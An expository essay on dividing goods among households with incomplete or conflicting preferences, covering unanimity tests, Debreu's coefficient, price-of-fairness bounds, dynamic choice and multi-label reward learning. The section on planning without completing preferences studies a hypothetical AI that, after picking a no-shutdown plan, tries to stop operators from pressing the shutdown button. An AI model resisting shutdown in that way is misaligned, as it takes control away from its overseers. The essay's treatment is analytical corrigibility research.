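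| More land for Finn and Grace | 1.071 | 0.990 | 1.132 | 1.051 |

Hugo loses 0.010 by moving from the equal split to the last allocation, so the four people don't all prefer it, but each of the others gains at least 0.051. If the households have equal weight, or any weights that give Eva and Hugo's household up to about 83 per cent, the last allocation has a higher weighted total than the equal split whichever member represents each household. The executor can therefore rank some pairs of allocations that unanimity leaves unranked, but may approve a change that takes Hugo below the equal share.

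The executor still can't rank the 0.2-hectare swap against the 0.3-hectare swap. The larger swap has the higher total if Eva and Finn represent their households, but the smaller swap has the higher total if Hugo and Grace represent them. Changing the households' weights makes no difference, because both households are divided in the same way.

The worst-case rule does settle this choice. If Θ includes equal weights, the rule picks the swap of 0.2 hectares over every other allocation, as leximin did. Its drawback appears when the executor considers lotteries. Suppose Ada and Ben have equal claims to one piano, which each values at 1, and Θ includes every weighting. Giving the piano to either has a worst-case score of 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and so has a worst-case score of 0.5.

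Many people would also prefer the coin toss, and in 1967 Peter Diamond used a case like this to criticise Harsanyi's theorem. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum gives the toss the same score as handing Ada the piano. But once the coin has landed, the worst-case rule ranks tossing it again above giving the winner the piano.

Danan suggests combining the two methods. The executor first checks whether all the weightings agree, and uses the worst-case score only when they don't. The combined method still leads to incoherent choices in some of the cases where the weightings disagree.

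### Dividing one kind of good at a time

Mandler argues that a utilitarian ranking can leave some pairs of allocations unranked and still identify a single best allocation. People who can't decide how much one kind of good matters relative to another may still have clear views about each kind separately. A planner can then divide each kind of good without comparing it with the others.

The couples' scores have this structure. Taking the logarithm of *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ doesn't change anyone's ranking of bundles, and it turns the score into

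*a* ln *m* + (1 − *a*) ln *w*.

Eva and Hugo disagree about *a*, the importance of meadow relative to woodland, but both value meadow in proportion to ln *m* and woodland in proportion to ln *w*. The planner only has to decide how to weigh one household's gain in meadow against the other's, and likewise for woodland.

The planner then ranks one allocation above another if the first has at least as high a weighted total for each kind of land and a higher total for at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked. But because the utilities are strictly concave, exactly one division of each kind of land gives the highest total for that kind. The value of meadow to a household doesn't depend on how much woodland it has, so the planner can choose the best divisions of meadow and woodland together, and the resulting allocation ranks above every other.

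The best allocation depends on the weights.

| Eva and Hugo's share of the meadow weight | Eva and Hugo's share of the woodland weight | Best allocation | Efficient? | Equal share for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Equal split | No | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | Swap of 0.2 hectares | Yes | Yes |
| 35% | 65% | Swap of 0.3 hectares | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 70% | Swap of 0.4 hectares | Yes | No |

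With equal weights, the planner recommends the equal split, although all four people would prefer a swap of 0.2 hectares. Mandler acknowledges that this can happen and says a strict utilitarian would put the planner's judgment first. That ranking is hard to defend when the couples could trade among themselves and nobody would lose.

A planner can avoid the conflict by choosing weights that fit the tastes within each household. The weights for the swap of 0.2 hectares match Hugo's and Grace's tastes, and the weights for the two larger swaps fall between the tastes of each household's two members. Mandler also proves that the conflict disappears when preferences are incomplete enough. For example, the equal split became efficient when Iris moved in with Eva and Hugo. A planner using equal weights would then no longer recommend an inefficient allocation.

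Mandler is right that a planner can reach a single answer without settling Eva and Hugo's disagreement. But in this example the answer depends mostly on the weights, since different weights support each of the swaps the executor was choosing between. Mandler says that incompleteness makes comparing people neither harder nor easier, so an executor who couldn't justify a particular set of weights for single people can't justify one for couples either.

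The optimum may not be unique if the goods affect each other's value, as when sheep need meadow for grazing and woodland for shelter. Mandler shows that the set of utilitarian optima is still much smaller than the set of efficient allocations. With ten goods and 100 people with incomplete preferences, the efficient allocations can vary in 990 independent ways, while the people's weighted totals at the utilitarian optima can vary in at most nine.

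The method applies only to dividing a fixed stock of goods. If the family could clear some woodland to make more meadow, the planner would have to compare woodland with meadow after all. Mandler gives the example of deciding how much people should consume now and how much they should give up to reduce carbon pollution.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The executor knows exactly how much land each household will get, but many decisions depend on uncertain events. People may then agree on a choice only because they both want different things and disagree about the probabilities.

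Suppose Clara and David own a plot worth 2 to each of them, and someone offers to exchange it for a plot beside a proposed road. Clara wants to open a shop, so the new plot is worth 3 to her if the council builds the road and 0 if it doesn't. David wants quiet, so it is worth 0 to him with the road and 3 without it. Clara thinks the chance of a road is 80 per cent, and David thinks it is 20 per cent. Each expects the new plot to be worth 2.4, so both want the exchange.

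The exchange benefits Clara only if the true chance of a road is above two thirds, and David only if it is below one third, so at least one of them would do better to refuse. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two men who both want a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. Similarly, Ben and his neighbour both expected to gain from his sale of a ticket that pays out if the council builds the road, but the ticket only moves money between them.

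In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2016), Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that a group has no good reason to follow it. Such agreement also causes a formal problem for Harsanyi's approach. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different beliefs, as Pivato and Tchouante recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022). Unless one person dictates the outcome, an executor who maximises expected utility generally can't respect every unanimous preference.

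Gilboa and colleagues proposed following a unanimous preference only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events that matter. Under this rule, the executor has to add up weighted utilities and use a weighted average of people's beliefs. The rule would not require the executor to follow Clara and David's agreement, because they disagree about the road.

But people can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. To adapt an example from Pivato and Tchouante, suppose Ann and Bob are looking for a spring. At first both think there is a 49 per cent chance that it is in the north field, 2 per cent that it is in the middle field and 49 per cent that it is in the south field. Ann's survey then rules out the south field and Bob's rules out the north field, but neither knows the other's result.

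One plan pays each of them 100 if the spring is in either outer field, and the other pays each of them 100 if it is in the middle field. Ann is now 96 per cent sure that the spring is in the north field, and Bob is 96 per cent sure that it is in the south field. Both think the first plan has a 96 per cent chance of paying, so under the rule from Gilboa and colleagues, the executor should choose it. But the two surveys together show that the spring is in the middle field. The executor would have avoided this mistake by asking Ann and Bob for their evidence as well as their probabilities.

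### Almost everyone agrees

An executor who finds full unanimity too demanding might rank *x* above *y* when one person can't compare them and everyone else prefers *x*. Sakamoto (2024) shows in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* that this rule can produce a cycle, even though nobody prefers *y* when it ranks *x* higher.

In Sakamoto's example, three people could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist, with a career ranked A+, A or A−. Each person prefers a higher rank within the same career but can't compare different careers, whatever their ranks. The table shows six allocations, with the three people named Mia, Noah and Olga.

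| Allocation | Mia | Noah | Olga | Who can't compare it with the next allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar, A | Artisan, A+ | Artist, A− | Olga |
| 2 | Scholar, A− | Artisan, A | Scholar, A+ | Mia |
| 3 | Artist, A+ | Artisan, A− | Scholar, A | Noah |
| 4 | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | Scholar, A− | Olga |
| 5 | Artist, A− | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | Mia |
| 6 | Scholar, A+ | Artist, A− | Artist, A | Noah |

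Mia and Noah both prefer allocation 1 to allocation 2, because each has the same career in both but a higher rank in allocation 1. Olga can't compare being an A− artist with being an A+ scholar, so the rule ranks allocation 1 above allocation 2. It likewise ranks allocation 2 above allocation 3, and so on down to allocation 6, which it ranks above allocation 1. Whichever of the six the executor chooses, the rule ranks another one higher.

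The cycle is possible because people can drop from A+ to A− in one career and then return to A+ by changing to another. The rule counts the two drops but not the change. Sakamoto proves that a cycle can arise for any number of people, even if the rule requires all but one of them to prefer the higher-ranked option.

Ties cause a similar problem. Suppose the executor treats two allocations as equally good when one person can't compare them and everyone else is indifferent. Mia could then go from being an A scholar to an A artist and then to an A+ scholar, and the executor would have to call all three allocations equally good. If Noah and Olga later made the same changes, everyone would be better off than at the start, but the executor would still have to call the first and last allocations equally good.

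The unanimous ranking of parts avoids these cycles. If Olga can't compare two careers because different parts of her prefer different ones, one part objects at every step where she is undecided, so the executor leaves the two allocations unranked. But one undecided person can then block a change that everybody else wants. To avoid that, the executor would have to put the careers on a common scale, which requires the comparison that Olga couldn't make.

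## Measuring the efficiency that unanimity costs

An executor who requires that nobody envy anybody must give identical bundles to Hugo, to Grace, and to Eva and Finn, even though Hugo and Grace would both gain by trading. That may be a good reason to weaken the no-envy test, depending on how much the trade is worth.

### Why total utility can mislead

The usual way to measure a loss of efficiency is to add up everyone's utilities and see how far the total falls. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) define the price of fairness as the percentage by which the total under a fair allocation falls short of the highest possible total.

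At the equal split, Hugo, Grace, Eva and Finn each score 1, so the total is 4. The highest possible total is 6, which the executor gets by giving all the land to Eva and Finn. They share their bundle, so each hectare counts toward both their scores, and each of them scores 3 from three hectares of meadow and three of woodland. By this measure, the equal split loses a third of the highest possible utility. But most of that loss isn't waste, because the executor could avoid it only by leaving Hugo and Grace with nothing.

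The price of fairness also depends on the scale of each person's scores. If the executor multiplies Hugo's scores by ten, the equal split totals 13, while giving Hugo everything produces the highest total, 30. The price of fairness therefore rises from 33 to 57 per cent. Researchers often fix the scales by assuming that everyone values the whole estate equally. The original scores already meet that condition, since all four people score the whole estate at 3, but giving everything to the couple still produces the highest total.

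### Debreu's coefficient

The economist Gerard Debreu proposed a measure that doesn't need utility scales. Debreu (1951), in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, set out to put a number on the "dead loss" in an inefficient economy. The coefficient is the smallest share of the available resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now. For recipients with several parts, it is

ρ = the smallest *r* for which some division of *r* × *E* gives every part *i* at least *uᵢ*(*xᵢ*),

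where *E* is the whole estate and *xᵢ* is the bundle that the part's recipient holds now. The waste is 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.95, for example, 5 per cent of every good could disappear without harming anyone, provided the executor divided the rest well.

The definition compares each part's new bundle only with that part's old one, so multiplying Hugo's scores by ten doesn't change the coefficient. When everyone wants more of each good, an efficient allocation has a coefficient of 1, because if less land were enough, the executor could hand out the rest and make somebody better off. If preferences are also strictly convex, any inefficient allocation has a coefficient below 1.

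The coefficient measures only waste. It does not show who would gain if the executor removed the waste, or whether the present division is fair.

### The loss in the three-household economy

Suppose Hugo values a bundle at *m*ᵃ*w*¹⁻ᵃ, with *a* below 0.5, and Grace has the opposite taste, with an exponent of 1 − *a* on *m*. One member of the couple has an exponent on *m* below Hugo's and the other has one above Grace's, so the equal split is still the only division that avoids all envy.

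If Hugo and Grace could trade at a price of 1, Hugo would end up with 2*a* hectares of meadow and 2(1 − *a*) of woodland, and Grace with the reverse. Trade would multiply both their scores by

*g* = (2*a*)ᵃ (2(1 − *a*))¹⁻ᵃ.

Their scores rise and fall in proportion to the size of their bundles. The executor could therefore divide both amounts in each bundle by *g*, and Hugo and Grace would be exactly as well off as at the equal split. Together they would need 2/*g* hectares of each good instead of 2. The couple would keep one hectare of each, so the waste is

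1 − ρ = ⅔ (1 − 1/*g*).

No smaller amount of land would do. Hugo and Grace each need at least 2/*g* hectares to keep their scores at 1. Eva's and Finn's values of *a* lie on either side of 0.5, so some weighted average of the logarithms of their scores equals ½ ln *m* + ½ ln *w*. If neither score falls below 1, this average can't be negative, so *m* × *w* is at least 1 and the couple needs at least 2 hectares. The three households therefore need at least 2 + 4/*g* of the 6 hectares.

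| Hugo's and Grace's values of *a* | Gain from trade (*g*) | Share of all land wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.020 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.086 | 5.3% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.213 | 11.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.445 | 20.5% |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1.891 | 31.4% |

These figures follow from the formulas above and don't come from a published estimate. Each row assumes the couple's tastes are more extreme than Hugo's and Grace's. In the last row, their values could be 0.005 and 0.995.

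With the original tastes, the waste is about 400 square metres of meadow and the same of woodland, out of three hectares of each. An executor might well accept that to avoid a family quarrel. But as *a* falls towards zero, the waste approaches two of the estate's six hectares, or one third, because Hugo then has almost no use for his hectare of meadow and Grace has almost none for her hectare of woodland.

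Adding single people increases the waste, even though the couple's share of the land shrinks. Suppose 50 single people have an *a* of 0.1, another 50 have an *a* of 0.9, and the two members of one couple have values of 0.05 and 0.95. The couple receive less than 1 per cent of the land, but their disagreement forces all 101 households to hold the same bundle, which wastes about 30 per cent of the land.

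More goods can raise the loss further. Suppose ten single people each care almost entirely about a different good, and one household has ten members with even more extreme versions of the same tastes. If there are 11 hectares of each good, each household must get one hectare of each. The single people then hold 90 of the 110 hectares that they barely value, so the waste approaches 82 per cent.

The equal split can waste land even when unanimity requires no loss of efficiency. When Ada, Ben, and Clara and David divide their inheritance, the equal split wastes 3.7 per cent of the land, but another allocation is both efficient and unanimously envy-free. If Clara's value of *a* were 0.68 instead of 0.67, and David's 0.32 instead of 0.33, Ada's and Ben's values would lie strictly between theirs. The equal split would then be the only unanimously envy-free allocation, and the efficiency lost to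 unanimity would rise from zero to 3.7 per cent.

If the executor kept the efficient allocation after this small change, Clara would score Ada's bundle at 1.048 and her own at 1.038. About 1 per cent more land would end her envy. Since nobody can measure tastes that precisely, it seems more sensible to use a test that allows a little envy than to waste almost 4 per cent of the estate removing it.

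Unanimous egalitarian equivalence can also be inefficient. When Eva and Hugo divide two hectares of each good with Finn and Grace, only the equal split passes this test, and it wastes 2.0 per cent of the land. The weaker tests based on leximin and the Nash product require no waste when Bade and Segal-Halevi's theorems apply.

### How published bounds differ

Most published work on the price of fairness is about how much fairness can lower total utility when each recipient has a single utility function. This loss can be very large even when nothing is wasted.

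Suppose 100 people divide ten plots. Ten of them each want only one plot, each a different one, and value it at 1. The other 90 value every plot at 0.1. The executor gets the highest possible total, 10, by giving each of the first ten the plot they want. Under the equal-share guarantee, each of the other 90 must get land worth at least 0.01 to them, so together they need nine tenths of the land. That leaves each of the first ten with a tenth of the plot they want. The total is then 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, which is 81 per cent below the maximum.

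Yet this allocation is efficient, so Debreu's coefficient is 1. An enthusiast could gain only by getting more of their own plot, which would take land from others who want it. Total utility is lower only because some land goes to people who value it less on this scale. With *n* people and √*n* plots, the highest total is about √*n*/2 times the fair one, so the ratio grows with the population.

Bounds of the same order hold for items that can't be split. In *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020) prove that requiring an allocation to be envy-free up to one good lowers total utility by at most a factor of order √*n*, and that no smaller order is possible. They prove the same for guaranteeing each person at least half their maximin share, which is the most they could be sure of getting if they divided the items into *n* bundles and received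 the worst one. Their algorithms find allocations that meet these bounds in polynomial time.

The efficiency loss also depends on which fair allocation the executor chooses. In *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) distinguish the loss at the best fair allocation from the loss at the worst, and call the latter the strong price of fairness. They study fairness tests that some allocation always passes, whereas earlier work on envy-freeness had to leave out cases like the single piano, where no envy-free allocation exists.

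Other papers vary the test or the measure. Bertsimas and colleagues give tight results for proportional fairness and for max-min fairness, which puts the worst-off first. *The efficiency of fair division* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) covers both goods and chores under proportionality, envy-freeness and equitability, which requires everyone to value their own bundle equally. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) replaces total utility with the utility of the worst-off person. This measure doesn't favor giving everything to one household, but the executor must still compare one person's utility with another's.

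None of these bounds applies directly to Eva and Finn, because each assumes complete preferences. An executor could combine the couple's scores with an aggregator and apply a published bound, but the result would depend on the aggregator. Debreu's coefficient is a better measure of the efficiency lost by requiring unanimity. If every recipient had one ranking and convex preferences, Foley's market would produce an efficient allocation without envy, so there would be no waste. The 1.3 per cent in the first row of the table is therefore due entirely to Eva and Finn's disagreement.

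### Vetoes over a series of choices

A household that keeps its vetoes may also lose something each time it faces a new offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve someone badly even when each choice looks reasonable on its own. If the parts of a recipient foresee this, they may prefer to give up some of their vetoes in advance.

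*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of a committee would make deals until the committee behaved like an agent with one utility function. John Wentworth had earlier defended the committee model of a rational agent, but Nate Soares persuaded him that this would happen.

In the paper's example, Wentworth and Lorell have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

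| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell receive three random offers to replace whatever pizza they have, and accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes pepperoni.

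Wentworth and Lorell could make a deal before any offers arrive. Wentworth would agree to let the pair swap mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell would agree to let it swap anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they would then rank all five toppings, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The deal may not suit both of them if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having each person give up his veto only with some probability, set to keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same. The deal's only effect is then to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both of them want.

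For example, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The chance of anchovy stays the same if Wentworth gives up his veto for certain and Lorell gives up his with probability two thirds.

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Randomised deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Pepperoni | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Anchovy | 14.1% | 14.1% |
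| Sausage | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The argument works whenever an agent prefers *B* to *A* but can't rank a third option *C* against either. Adding a preference for *C* over *A* with some probability makes *C* more likely to be the outcome, and adding a preference for *B* over *C* with some probability makes *C* less likely. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves *C* exactly as likely as before and shifts some probability from *A* to *B*.

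If the agent's preferences contain no such trio, they already fit a utility function, because any two options the agent can't rank compare the same way with every other option. The agent can therefore put those options in one group and give each group a number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to keep making deals until its behaviour fits a single utility function.

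They present this as a sketch and point out several problems. The members plan ahead when they make the deal but ignore the future when they respond to each offer. If they considered the future throughout, they might accept a mushroom pizza because somebody was likely to swap it for sausage. The deal would then have to depend on how much time was left and on what the members had learned. The members might also disagree about which offers to expect, or fail to agree on how to share the gains.

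### Planning without completing the preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested using incomplete preferences to design an AI system that doesn't resist being switched off. Such a system could prefer some outcomes to others with the same shutdown time, but would have gaps in its preferences between outcomes with different shutdown times. It would have no reason to spend resources on hastening or delaying its shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable system might close those gaps.

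Petersen (2023) argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can leave its preferences incomplete without wasting anything. An agent is "invulnerable" if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts one or passes up a sure gain.

An agent that picks freely among options it can't rank can end up with something worse than what it started with. Suppose Clara and David own the orchard plot and can swap it for the stream plot. If they do, someone will later offer them the orchard plot back, with some of its trees cut down, in exchange for the stream plot. The couple can't rank the stream plot against either version of the orchard, so each swap is permissible on its own. But if they make both, they replace a good orchard with a damaged one.

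Fixed vetoes would prevent this, because the couple would refuse both swaps, but the vetoes would also block useful deals like the one about pizza. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, avoids both problems by comparing whole plans. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan. At later steps, it also rules out any continuation that would complete a plan it could earlier have seen was worse than an alternative. Clara and David may keep the orchard or swap it for the stream, but they may not then swap the stream for the damaged orchard.

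Dynamic Strong Maximality extends a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's rule removes every option that is worse than another, and then any option that the agent finds exactly as good as one already removed. Petersen shows that an agent that follows Bradley's rule and plans by working backwards from its last choice can still miss a sure gain, a failure that Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents.

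The result holds for agents that work backwards, agents that make a new plan at every step, and agents that commit to their first plan. It also covers uncertain events. For agents that replan, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. The proof for agents that work backwards doesn't need this condition.

In the pizza example, Wentworth and Lorell each have an expected utility of 3.23 if they keep their vetoes. If both give them up for certain, Wentworth's rises to 3.34 and Lorell's to 3.25. An agent using Petersen's rule would compare the two plans at the start and reject the one that keeps the vetoes, without needing a contract. The example therefore shows that judging each offer separately lowers expected utility, but not that incomplete preferences do so by themselves.

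The agent's preferences would still be incomplete. It could follow Wentworth's ranking throughout, which would give him 3.44 and Lorell 3.06, or follow Lorell's, which would give Lorell 3.44 and Wentworth 2.97. Neither plan is better for both, so the rule allows either.

### What counts as a loss

In a discussion below Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the moment when the agent picks a plan. After that, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An AI system might at first be equally willing to plan for shutdown or for no shutdown, but if it picked no shutdown, it might then try to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

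Petersen replies that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up. But the mule could just as well have chosen the water, and might do so next time. On this view, Thornley's proposal depends on the system having no reason at the outset to make one shutdown time more likely than another. The proposal places further conditions on how the system chooses, and Petersen acknowledges not having worked out exactly how they combine with the new rule.

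The agent may also discover choices it hadn't known about. Petersen proves that its gaps can't all disappear then, provided that preferences and comparability are transitive and there are no chance events. For example, if an agent can compare orchards with orchards and streams with streams, but never an orchard with a stream, experience may teach it to reject the worse orchards and the worse streams, but it will still be free to choose between the best of each. The case with both chance events and unforeseen choices remains open. Petersen's website lists a paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

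Petersen's theorems rebut the claim that incomplete preferences force an agent to do worse by its own standards. They don't fully resolve Wentworth's worry about shutdown, because operators need to know what a system will do after it has picked a plan, and a system that was indifferent between plans beforehand could still be hard to stop at that point.

Another disagreement is about gains that exist only before a chance event. Suppose a coin toss will give Clara and David either the orchard plot or the stream plot. Whichever they get, someone will offer them the other plot plus £100 in exchange. Always accepting gives them the same even chance of each plot as always refusing, plus £100.

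But once the coin has landed, one spouse will object to the swap. If the coin gives them the orchard, Clara may not think that the stream plot and £100 make up for losing it. Whichever way the coin lands, the couple can't rank what they would have if they accepted against what they would have if they refused. So refusing doesn't guarantee a worse outcome, even though accepting gives better odds.

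Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent should prefer the gamble with the better odds. Under the opposing principle, an agent may refuse to prefer a gamble if it knows that the alternative won't give it an outcome it likes less. Wentworth and Lorell count losses by the odds, since their deal improves the mixture of pizzas but not every evening. An agent that follows Petersen's rule would also accept the swaps if each spouse judged lotteries by expected utility, because both would prefer that plan before the coin toss. The two sides therefore disagree less about this gain than about whether an agent that plans for it has completed its preferences.

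Eva and Finn can't remove the loss in their own economy by making this kind of deal with each other. After Hugo and Grace swap 0.2 hectares, a coin toss between Hugo's bundle and Grace's would give Eva and Finn an expected score of 0.988 each, less than the 1 they get from their own bundles. But all four people could agree to drop the unanimous test for envy and choose the efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocation, which would raise everyone's score from 1 to 1.013.

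## Learning several reward signals from human comparisons

The executor in the inheritance examples knows how everyone scores every bundle. Developers who train an AI system usually have to estimate such scores, because few people can write down a formula for a good answer or good driving. They show a person, called a rater, two of the system's outputs and ask which is better. They use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

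Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that the rater prefers *x* is

P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))),

where exp(*z*) means *e* to the power *z*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if *x* is ahead by 1 and 95 per cent if it is ahead by 3. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer, and training looks for the rewards with the lowest total loss.

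The model gives each output a single number, so it has to rank every pair or call it a tie, which assumes that the rater's preferences are complete. Drago and colleagues note that developers usually count a tie as half a vote for each output and discard pairs that the rater can't compare, treating them as errors. If one drive was faster and the other safer, discarding the pair also discards the evidence that speed and safety conflict.

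Forcing people to choose may not help either. Drago and colleagues cite experiments by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992), who found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. In a later study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

### Four labels instead of two

Drago and colleagues let the rater say that the first output is better, worse, equal or incomparable. They assume that the rater has a separate utility for each objective, so the rater is a recipient whose parts are objectives such as speed and safety. A model of the rater takes the differences in utility between the two outputs and gives a probability for each label. Drago and colleagues want it to meet four conditions:

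- "Better" becomes the most likely label as the first output becomes far better on every objective.
- "Worse" becomes the most likely label as the first output becomes far worse on every objective.
- "Equal" is the most likely label when the differences are close to zero.
- "Incomparable" becomes the most likely label as the first output becomes far better on some objectives and equally far worse on the rest.

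With two or more objectives, no model that meets these seemingly mild conditions has a convex loss for every label. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a training method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between the rewards.

To see why the conditions rule this out, suppose the loss for every label is convex. Imagine a line of pairs of drives. At one end, the first drive is much faster and much less safe than the second. At the other end, it is much slower and much safer, and in the middle the two drives are equal. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of the four labels at both ends, so its probability there is more than a quarter. Its loss therefore levels off at both ends, and a convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat. So "incomparable" has the same probability, *p*, along the whole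 line. In the middle, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so *p* is less than a half.

"Equal" must also be less likely than *p* at the ends. If its probability levelled off above zero at one end, its loss would level off there too. A convex loss can't rise towards an end where it levels off, so "equal" couldn't become less likely in that direction. Its probability must therefore fall to zero at both ends, where "better" and "worse" share the remaining 1 − *p*. Neither can exceed *p*, and *p* is less than a half, so both stay above zero there. Their losses therefore level off at both ends, and a convex loss that does this is constant, so their probabilities are constant too. Since the other three labels have constant probabilities, "equal" must as well, and its probability is zero everywhere. This contradicts the requirement that "equal" be the most likely label in the middle.

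### One pair through the formula

The model that Drago and colleagues propose gives each label a score. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the differences in utility on each objective, and δ̄ is their average, the scores are

better: (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/2,

worse: −(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/2,

equal: α,

incomparable: γ √((δ₁ − δ̄)² + (δ₂ − δ̄)² + …) + β.

The probability of a label is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants α and β reflect how readily the rater says "equal" or "incomparable", and γ reflects how sensitive the rater is to conflict. With only one objective and no "incomparable" label, this becomes Roger Davidson's 1970 model of ties. Removing "equal" as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

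Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.5, and the first drive is better by 5 on speed and worse by 4 on safety. The total difference is 1, so "better" scores 0.5 and "worse" scores −0.5. The two differences average 0.5, and each is 4.5 away from that average. "Incomparable" therefore scores 0.5 × √(4.5² + 4.5²), or about 3.18. The four exponentials are 1.65 for "better", 0.61 for "worse", 2.72 for "equal" and 24.1 for "incomparable", so the rater has an 83 per cent chance of saying "incomparable".

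| Speed | Safety | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable | "Better" under Bradley-Terry, using the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% | 50% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 27.6% | 10.2% | 45.5% | 16.7% | 73% |
| +5 | −4 | 5.7% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 82.9% | 73% |
| +3 | +2 | 74.2% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 8.7% | 99% |
| +5 | 0 | 58.5% | 0.4% | 13.0% | 28.1% | 99% |

Bradley-Terry uses only the total reward across objectives, so it can't distinguish a slight improvement on both objectives from a large gain on one and a large loss on the other when the totals are the same. The four-label model does distinguish these cases.

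The last row shows a weakness. The first drive is faster and just as safe, so there is no conflict, but the model still gives "incomparable" a probability of 28 per cent because the score measures how much the differences vary in size, even if none is negative. With γ above about 0.71, "incomparable" could become more likely than "better" in such cases.

Drago and colleagues show that their model can meet both requirements below with two or three objectives, but that no value of γ meets both with four or more. Suppose the first output leads by 1 on three objectives and trails by 1 on the fourth. Then "better" scores 1 and "incomparable" scores 1.73γ + β. For "incomparable" to score higher as these differences grow, γ must be more than 0.58. If the first output instead leads by 1 on one objective and ties on the rest, "better" scores 0.5 and "incomparable" scores 0.87γ + β. For "better" to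 score higher however large the lead, γ must be at most 0.58.

Unlike the unanimous test, the formula adds utilities across objectives, so in the third row a gain of 5 in speed outweighs a loss of 4 in safety, and "better" is more likely than "worse".

### What the labels leave unknown

Drago and colleagues prove bounds on the gap between the learned label probabilities and the true ones, assuming that the rater follows the model and that each utility is a weighted sum of known features. If training finds the best possible fit, the bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving them takes about four times as many comparisons.

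Because the loss isn't convex, training may instead stop at a local minimum. The bound then has an extra term that is proportional to how often the rater says "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data. With two objectives, a developer can avoid this by solving a finite number of convex problems and keeping the best answer. For three, Drago and colleagues leave finding an efficient method as an open problem.

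Even a perfect fit to the labels doesn't fully determine the rewards, because the label probabilities depend only on the total of the differences between two outputs across the objectives and how spread out those differences are. With three objectives, for example, one output might gain 3 on the first and match the other output on the remaining two, or it might lose 1 on the first and gain 2 on each of the others. Both cases have a total of 3 and the same spread, so the model gives them the same label probabilities. Changing all the rater's utilities in this way would leave every label probability unchanged, so a developer could learn rewards that show a conflict between objectives where there is none.

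With two objectives, the comparisons determine the rewards much more closely. The developer can't tell which objective is which or how large the conflict between them is, but the only other unknowns are constants that don't affect any choice. The comparisons determine the total reward for any number of objectives. These results assume that the comparisons are varied enough.

This affects which policies a developer can find. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Suppose the developer has learned rewards that fit the labels perfectly, chooses a weight for each objective, and looks for the policy with the highest weighted total. If the weights are equal, that policy always maximizes the rater's own total too.

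With two objectives, every policy found this way is also best for some weighting of the rater's true utilities, but the developer may miss some efficient policies. If the developer sets γ at twice its true value, the learned rewards understate the conflict by half. Putting all the weight on speed is then equivalent to putting 75 per cent of the weight on the true utility for speed and 25 per cent on that for safety, so the developer can't find policies that require a more extreme weighting.

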